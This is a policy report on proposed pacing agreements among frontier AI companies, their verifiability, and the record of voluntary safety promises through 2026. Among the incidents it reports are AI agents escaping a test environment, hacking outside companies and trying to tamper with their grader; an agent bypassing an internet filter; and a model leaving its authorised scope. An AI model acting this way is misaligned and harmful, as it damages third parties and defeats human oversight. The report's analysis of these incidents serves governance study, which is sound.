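# Pacing agreements between frontier AI companies: what would make their commitments verifiable

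## What a pacing agreement is and who has proposed one

A pacing agreement is a joint commitment by competing AI companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, so that safety work has time to keep up. It concerns only frontier developers, the handful of companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026 these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The group can change as companies fall too far behind or catch up.

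A company that paces its work continues it, but more slowly or with compulsory checks along the way, whereas a pause temporarily stops a named activity, such as a training run or a release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both made this distinction when they endorsed pacing in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports a statement in which Altman said that progress would continue to be rapid. The distinction matters in drafting an agreement. An outsider can in principle establish whether a training run has stopped, but establishing whether a company has slowed down also requires a measure of speed and some idea of how fast the company would have gone otherwise.

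Verification is how someone other than the company that made a commitment can establish whether the company kept it. A company's blog post saying it kept its commitment isn't verification, even if the post is honest.

The worry behind most recent proposals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. People use the term in a strict and a loose sense. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". Three months later, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Both statements can be true if he meant partial automation of AI research. But a contract clause triggered by "recursive self-improvement" would already apply in the loose sense and not in the strict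 one, so the drafters have to say which they mean.

Commitments to slow down come in four forms, which differ in who can act when a company breaks its word. In a unilateral promise, one company announces what it will do, and no competitor can enforce it. For example, Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that Anthropic decided to put off training its next model until at least January 2027. Parallel promises are unilateral promises that match. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the AI commentator Zvi, notes with approval that Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to letting in outside evaluators. Neither company owes this to the other. A contract between companies gives each signatory a claim on the rest. A law binds companies whether they agreed or not, and a public authority enforces it.

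### Why a company hesitates to slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation in the usual way, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than they needed to be. Suppose companies A and B each decide every quarter whether to slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including revenue, market position and its own share of the risk that something goes badly wrong.

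| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B slows, company A gets 3 by slowing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both companies race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed.

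If the companies choose only once, being able to see each other's choice changes nothing, because B still prefers 5 to 3 after watching A slow down. It can change their choices if they see in time to respond. For example, each company could slow for as long as the other does, and race once it catches the other racing. Over four quarters, A then gets 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 if both slow. If A races from the start, it gets 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 if B notices after one quarter, 5 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 12 if B takes two quarters, which is the same as A would have got by keeping its word, and 20 if B never notices.

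This example breaks down in the fourth quarter, when B has no time left to respond. A does best by slowing for three quarters and racing in the last, which is worth 14. B can anticipate this and race a quarter earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, so both companies race from the start. Cooperation holds up only when nobody knows which quarter is the last. Suppose the contest continues after each quarter with probability *p*, and cheating takes *k* quarters to detect. With these payoffs, slowing down is the better choice as long as *p* to the power of *k* is at least one half. The agreement survives a detection lag of up to six quarters at *p* = 0.9, but only one at *p* = 0.7. So the closer the companies think they are to a decisive lead, the faster verification has to work.

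This argument assumes that a company would rather win the race than have everyone slow down, but the companies describe themselves differently. OpenAI wrote on 30 November 2026 that it would rather never build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than build it in a way that gives up human control. If we take this statement at face value, each 5 in the table becomes a 2. Slowing is then the best response to a rival that slows, though racing is still the best response to one that races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A should slow down if it thinks the chance that B will do so is at least one half, and reliable information about B is enough for A to decide, without any threat.

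Which table is right matters a great deal for drafting an agreement. Verification is enough in an assurance game, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty for violations. A cautious drafter should probably plan for the prisoner's dilemma, since a company with those preferences has a strong incentive to talk as though it had assurance-game preferences.

### The proposals from 2023 to November 2026

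The oldest and most fully worked-out scheme comes from *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Alaga and Schuett. It ties the duty to pause to a trigger, meaning a measured event or threshold at which a duty begins. The trigger in this scheme is a failed test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find security flaws in software. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research. The other developers receive notice and do the same with their own similar models. The developer of the failed model then contains it, works out why it failed and makes it safer. Work resumes when the model passes a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the danger threshold that stopped the work.

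They did not define what level of danger is enough or which models count as "similar", and a contract would need to define both. They did specify who does what in four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks compliance | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, a third party or both | Nobody; only public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
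| Pausing agreement | A third party that the developers commission | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An external auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

Alaga and Schuett ranked voluntary pausing last. They doubted that developers would sign a binding pausing agreement, and pointed out that a signatory could always keep training and pay the fine. For the near term, they favoured a mutual auditor, where each company signs separately with the same outside body and authorises it to alert the others. The companies have the same obligations to the auditor but none directly to each other, which places the arrangement between a set of parallel promises and a contract among rivals. They recognised that developers might balk, because a single auditor with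 discretion could cost a company billions of dollars in revenue.

The idea stayed academic until the companies began to report how much of their own research AI was doing. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic backed a pause only if well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. It argued that a company that stopped alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever carried on, the outcome shown in the top right-hand cell of the payoff table. CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* reports that Anthropic also wanted rules on what would start and end a pause and on who would oversee it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated,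 verifiable pause for frontier AI* observed that labs had no way to confirm that rivals had stopped, no agreed thresholds, and no body with the standing to call a halt.

In July employees of the frontier developers took up the same theme in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One version carries 1,171 names, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Axios counted more than 1,200. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would need, which they say the world lacks. They do not ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that labs should start designing such mechanisms without waiting for the government.

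That same month, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. They hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The September proposal cites this incident. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" that scored them.

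Amodei conceded that the incident did little damage. His case for pacing extrapolates from it. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a group of agents just as badly aligned with human wishes but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet. The incident is good evidence of how such agents can behave, but the timeline is his own estimate.

He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He thought this would partly require government help, for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the second step is a pacing agreement in the sense used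 here, and the evaluators are meant to make it verifiable.

Altman agreed within days and said that OpenAI saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work to give the public confidence, for instance through independent auditors. He did not say that rivals could agree on joint speed limits without legal protection.

On 30 November both companies published again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from what companies should agree on to what legislators should require. His five principles, which the Japanese outlet Mynavi News sets out in the most detail, apply to companies at or near the frontier:

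1. Developers assess the risks of a model before they release it, and also when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. They disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party that the government has authorised, tests and audits models. The authorities can block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Developers admit embedded evaluators.
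4. Developers wait, for something like 60 to 90 days, before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. Models that reach a given level of capability have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities can stop their training or deployment.

OpenAI published its essay *People must remain in control of the future* the same day. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* credits it to Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company. The essay has two principles. The first is that there should be limits, which can move over time, on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would base these thresholds largely on a statistic called perplexity.

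The two essays overlap on thresholds but differ on what to limit and how to make the limit binding. Amodei wants a law to limit speed, with a waiting period that would apply however capable the models became. OpenAI wants a ceiling on capability, which would have no effect until a model came near it. It asks for "common standards" among developers but doesn't specify whether they would rest on a contract, a statute or goodwill.

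### Objections to pacing, and the replies

Many critics suspect that pacing protects the companies that propose it. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", according to Fortune. Anthropic published its June proposal three days after filing to go public, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus told Outlook Business that the company did not really want a pause and was playing to investors. Leo Fan, who founded a computing startup, argued in the Miami Herald that a pause only a few labs could implement begins to look like a competitive moat. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks why the industry should police itself.

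This criticism has some merit. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays the leader, and Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He replies that Anthropic took the first step alone and, in words Zvi quotes, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", which is why he calls for a law. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI liked the November essay but didn't believe it. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he points out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

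Nobody outside the company can determine its motive, and a drafter can mostly leave that question alone. Alaga and Schuett raised the opposite danger, that companies lagging behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. Who decides when an agreement applies matters more than motive, because that can make it favour the leader or the followers.

Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear that a slowdown by the US alone would let Chinese developers take the lead, since their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. In the payoff table, China is a third player that has signed no agreement. Anthropic's June proposal addressed this by requiring labs in several countries to stop together, which the Council on Foreign Relations called an extremely complex process of arms control. Amodei's later plan drops that condition. Democratic countries can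 begin on their own, and export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment are meant to keep China from catching up in the meantime. Altman said that no amount of competitive pressure on America should justify recklessness.

The export-control reply is reasonable if the slowdown causes a delay shorter than the American lead. It gets weaker as that lead shrinks, so a drafter who relies on it should limit how much of the lead the agreement may use up.

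Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI surpassing human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in Amodei's five principles would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argued that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so case-by-case approval would let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

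This last argument seems the most serious of the three, because it applies to every scheme that depends on tests, including the one in *Coordinated pausing*. It also applies in part to the permanent ban, since someone would have to decide which systems surpass human abilities. It does not apply to the interim pause on all advanced work.

Amodei replies that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits are great. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Zvi responds that the worry about authoritarian states disappears if they stop too, so Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Zvi also could find no explanation of why Amodei believes that safe development is possible, or why Anthropic would notice if it were not.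 Amodei's position is also hard to reconcile with a June post, quoted by Scientific American, in which Anthropic supported keeping "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier. Anthropic may want the option without wanting to use it, but the option has little value when the company's chief executive considers stopping infeasible.

### What exists in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a contract between frontier developers to limit the pace of their work. OpenAI's November essay is strong evidence that no such contract with working verification exists, because in it the company complains of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

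Most of the steps taken so far are unilateral. Anthropic has postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks and is trying out a 14-day waiting period on its own models. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The companies' promises about embedded evaluators are similar but separate, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document, recommends similar steps to the whole industry. The five principles outline a law that has not yet been passed. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing more advanced models after their leaders had called for a slower pace.

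## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary promises

Several of the public safety promises that frontier developers have made since 2023 resemble parts of a pacing agreement, though none amounts to a full one. Companies promised to publish a safety policy by a certain date, to set aside computing power for safety research, or to stop training a model that became too dangerous. Their record on these promises is the best available evidence of how they would treat a promise to slow down.

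A useful record of each promise covers what the company promised, the deadline, the evidence available to outsiders, and the outcome. The company may have kept, broken or rewritten the promise, or outsiders may be unable to tell. Rewritten promises need their own category because a company that openly withdraws a promise before it falls due hasn't deceived anyone, but a rival that slowed down because of the promise is no better off than if the company had broken it.

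### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models (deliberately try to make the models or their safeguards fail), share information about risks, and secure model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, develop ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

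Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments. They searched for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two team members independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

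| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 66.7% |
| IBM | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 43.4% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 36.7% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

The average was 53.3%. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of frontier developers. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the rest. Adobe's score may be a misprint, since the published averages are correct only if it scored 50%.

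The differences between types of promise matter more for a pacing agreement. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do. The commitment on identifying AI-generated content scored 92.2%, but that includes companies that make no audio or image models and so met it automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%. The commitment to reward people for reporting flaws scored 34.4%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing.

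Companies scored lowest on security for model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, which limits the average to 20.8%.

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no published evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish anything, and they have a decent reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. A point doesn't prove compliance either, because where the wording was vague, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if the company also acted against the commitment. For example, Meta got the point for protecting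 children because it partners with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. For example, a company that wants customers will describe what its model can do whether or not it has promised the White House to do so.

The July version of the promise covered only models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could argue that the promise did not apply to its models. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own most advanced one, so the signatories did not all have the same obligations.

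### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it would assess and manage severe risks, by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is close to a joint pledge to pause, but the companies made it to governments and the public, not to each other.

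Anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a given date. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to deliver at least one part of the promise. Later that year METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, counted twelve companies with published policies (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). The other eight signatories included all three Chinese companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two of the eight, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

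By late 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published, some after the deadline, and the other eight had broken their promise to publish. Establishing this required no inside access to the companies.

Judging what companies published is harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Schaffelder, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

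These scores measure how much a company promised, so a company could score 8% and still keep every promise it made. Schaffelder and colleagues found many commitments too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes the same problem and recommends that outsiders review whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission such reviews.

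*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (ETO AGORA, 2024) also contains an escape clause, under which companies' approaches "may evolve in the future" if they publish the changes and their reasons. This is sensible for a young science, but it also means that a company can loosen its thresholds, publish the change and its reasons in a blog post, and still comply with the letter of the commitments.

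### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes its index about twice a year. As of early December, the latest edition was from July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grades and those for two areas that bear on pacing: the companies' safety frameworks, and their plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

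| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | F | F |

One sentence in the index lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C+, but the company's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 required for a C+.

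The reviewers' most important finding for a pacing agreement was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. One reviewer noted that OpenAI's framework now lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. The reviewers also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

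In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. It also said that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. If a pacing agreement relied on notices like those in *Coordinated pausing*, where the developer of a failed model alerts the others, OpenAI would have to accept a duty it did not have in mid-2026.

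The grades are less useful. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and assumes that official reports are truthful. Some indicators measure agreement with the institute's views more than conduct, such as whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. A company could keep all its promises and still get an F because it had promised very little. The index is more reliable on changes in published policies, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

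### Promises in dispute

The scores don't show how promises fail. In five disputed cases, the companies usually had a defense, and it often depended on how the promise was worded.

OpenAI made the most specific promise in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem over the next four years. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

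Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In August 2024 he described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. The original promise covered a fixed amount of computing power and a single research problem, whereas "safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests in ChatGPT. The four years don't end until July 2027, but OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, and an outsider would need the company's internal accounts to check either version of the promise. OpenAI appears to have rewritten the promise, which former employees say it had already broken.

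Disputes about system cards, the documents in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards, are mostly about timing. The White House signatories promised a report for every significant new public release that the commitments covered, but set no deadline. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, which critics considered three weeks late. Google said that the release was experimental and that the card would come with general availability, which had not yet happened when the card was published. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

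The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card about six weeks later. Companies could decide for themselves what counted as a release, which models were significant and when the report was due, so they could delay a report without clearly breaking the promise.

xAI's safety framework is a simpler case. The company met the Seoul deadline with a draft that applied only to future models, and said it would publish a revised version within three months. The final version is dated 20 August 2025, about three months later than xAI had promised. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that nothing in the framework connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI did not answer the institute's latest survey. It kept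 its promise to publish, late, but the document commits it to very little.

Anthropic's change of policy matters most for a pacing agreement. From 2023, its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called the new position a "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors, and thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

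Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors went ahead. This is the situation in the top right-hand cell of the payoff table, and it is a reasonable argument against promising to pause alone. But the argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, the models had come closer to the point where the promise would take effect. Because Anthropic published the new text openly, this report classes the promise as rewritten. Competitors should still note that Anthropic rewrote the promise that would have hurt it most.

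The fifth dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project complained that the framework required models at that level to have safeguards against acting against their developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had deployed this one without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it did not believe this model could do. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

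OpenAI's interpretation may well be what it intended, but an outsider can't tell from the published documents. The company wrote the rule, interpreted it after the model had triggered it, and ran the tests that showed the exception applied. In a contract between rivals, an ambiguity like this would at least be resolved by someone other than the company that benefits from it.

### Promises that companies kept

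Companies kept some promises, when the work took fairly few resources or helped them with customers and governments. OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers access to their models. Companies published the twelve frameworks, whatever their quality, and all the leading companies publish reports on what their models can do.

Promises to share information are harder to judge. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that they had done so, but did not reveal which companies had shared what. This agreement among rivals therefore seems to work, though the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

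The promise of embedded evaluators is too recent to judge firmly. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them, but Zvi argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was providing the full employee-like access it had promised.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses in 2026 are a more direct test, because the companies stopped or delayed work they wanted to do. Most of the pauses followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

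OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Altman told Axios and other reporters that the breach had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August, OpenAI said that for two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. The pause did not cover other kinds of training. OpenAI decided when its controls were good enough to resume, and on 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, the model it had been preparing. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour in the attack, but their published reports did not confirm the pause.

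OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a finished model.) The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

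The scope of the pause is unclear because "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. The difference is large, since a lot of training can be done without tools. Most news outlets reported a pause in training. Under either reading, the pause did not cover less capable models. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so the decision depended on the company's own judgment. Outsiders could not tell whether that condition had been met, or even whether the pause had begun.

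On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among the company's researchers. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anyone can see whether a company has released a model to the public, so this promise is much easier to check than a pause in training. However, it does not cover internal deployment (the company's use of the model in its own work), which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

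Anthropic's partial pause in August also followed a security failure. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, the company disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks in which a model trains) for several weeks. Anthropic itself decided which environments counted as higher-risk. The pause did not cover other training, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Halting the evaluations may have been prudent, since Claude had broken out during tests, but it also reduced outside scrutiny during the pause.

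Meta said in September that it had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg mentioned this while arguing that the industry did not need to slow down together.

Anthropic announced its longest delay on 30 November, though no incident had forced it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off pretraining, the first stage of training a model, by at least six weeks. It wanted the time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, which is how well a model's behavior matches what people want. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

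The delay required staff as well as time. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company also said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

But according to Mynavi News, smaller-scale research and development continued, as did the use of existing models. Anthropic postponed the planned start from November to January 2027, and will postpone it again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It has not named an outside body that must agree. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period during which it won't use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety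 and security research once it has itself judged this safe, and much of the work on making a model more reliable could plausibly count as either kind of research.

An outsider would also need to know that Anthropic had meant to start in November. A company can easily announce a delay when nobody else has seen its original schedule. There is no particular reason to think Anthropic invented the date, but anyone drafting an agreement shouldn't give credit for a delay unless the company had filed its schedule with someone else beforehand.

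WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, an outside group, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The estimate covers only one kind of task, but it shows that outsiders can produce the baseline a pacing agreement needs when a company gives them access. At the new speed, Anthropic would achieve in six weeks what took it twelve weeks a year earlier, so any progress it still makes through smaller-scale research offsets more of its six-week delay.

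Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which doesn't fit the view that markets make any slowdown impossible. But a single day's trading is weak evidence, particularly as Amodei's essay also described how quickly Claude was helping the company replace outside software, and shares in several software companies fell.

### Releases since the September endorsements

After Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, Elon Musk, who controls xAI, joined Altman in agreeing with it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by the end of the month. OpenAI had started to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and continued to expand access after the essay, though it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

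Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Google DeepMind's chief executive had said earlier in the year that he would support a pause only if other companies and countries stopped too.

None of these releases broke a promise, because the leaders had endorsed a joint slowdown that did not yet exist. The models must also have been nearly finished by September. The releases are therefore weak evidence of whether the endorsements were sincere, but endorsing pacing had no visible effect on the release schedule in the first few weeks, apart from the one model that OpenAI held back over its behaviour in tests.

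### Verdicts, and what went with compliance

| Promise | Due | Evidence available to outsiders | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House signatories: report on significant new models | No date | Published reports | Mostly kept; lateness undefined |
| White House signatories: secure model weights | No date | Very little | Impossible to check |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: share information with government | No date | Public testing agreements | Kept |
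| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework | February 2025 | Published frameworks | 12 of 20 kept it, some late; 8 broke it |
| xAI: publish a revised framework | May 2025 | Date of publication | Kept about three months late |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for superalignment | July 2027 | Accounts from former staff | Rewritten, and reportedly broken |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta: pause at danger thresholds | When a model crosses one | Old and new policy texts | Rewritten |
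| OpenAI: safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Deployment | OpenAI's tests and its reading of the rule | Disputed; impossible to check |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: embedded evaluators | No date | Companies' and critics' accounts | Partly kept |
| OpenAI: September pause | Until confident in safeguards | OpenAI's statements | Impossible to check |
| Anthropic: no pretraining before January | January 2027 | Anthropic's statements | Not yet due |

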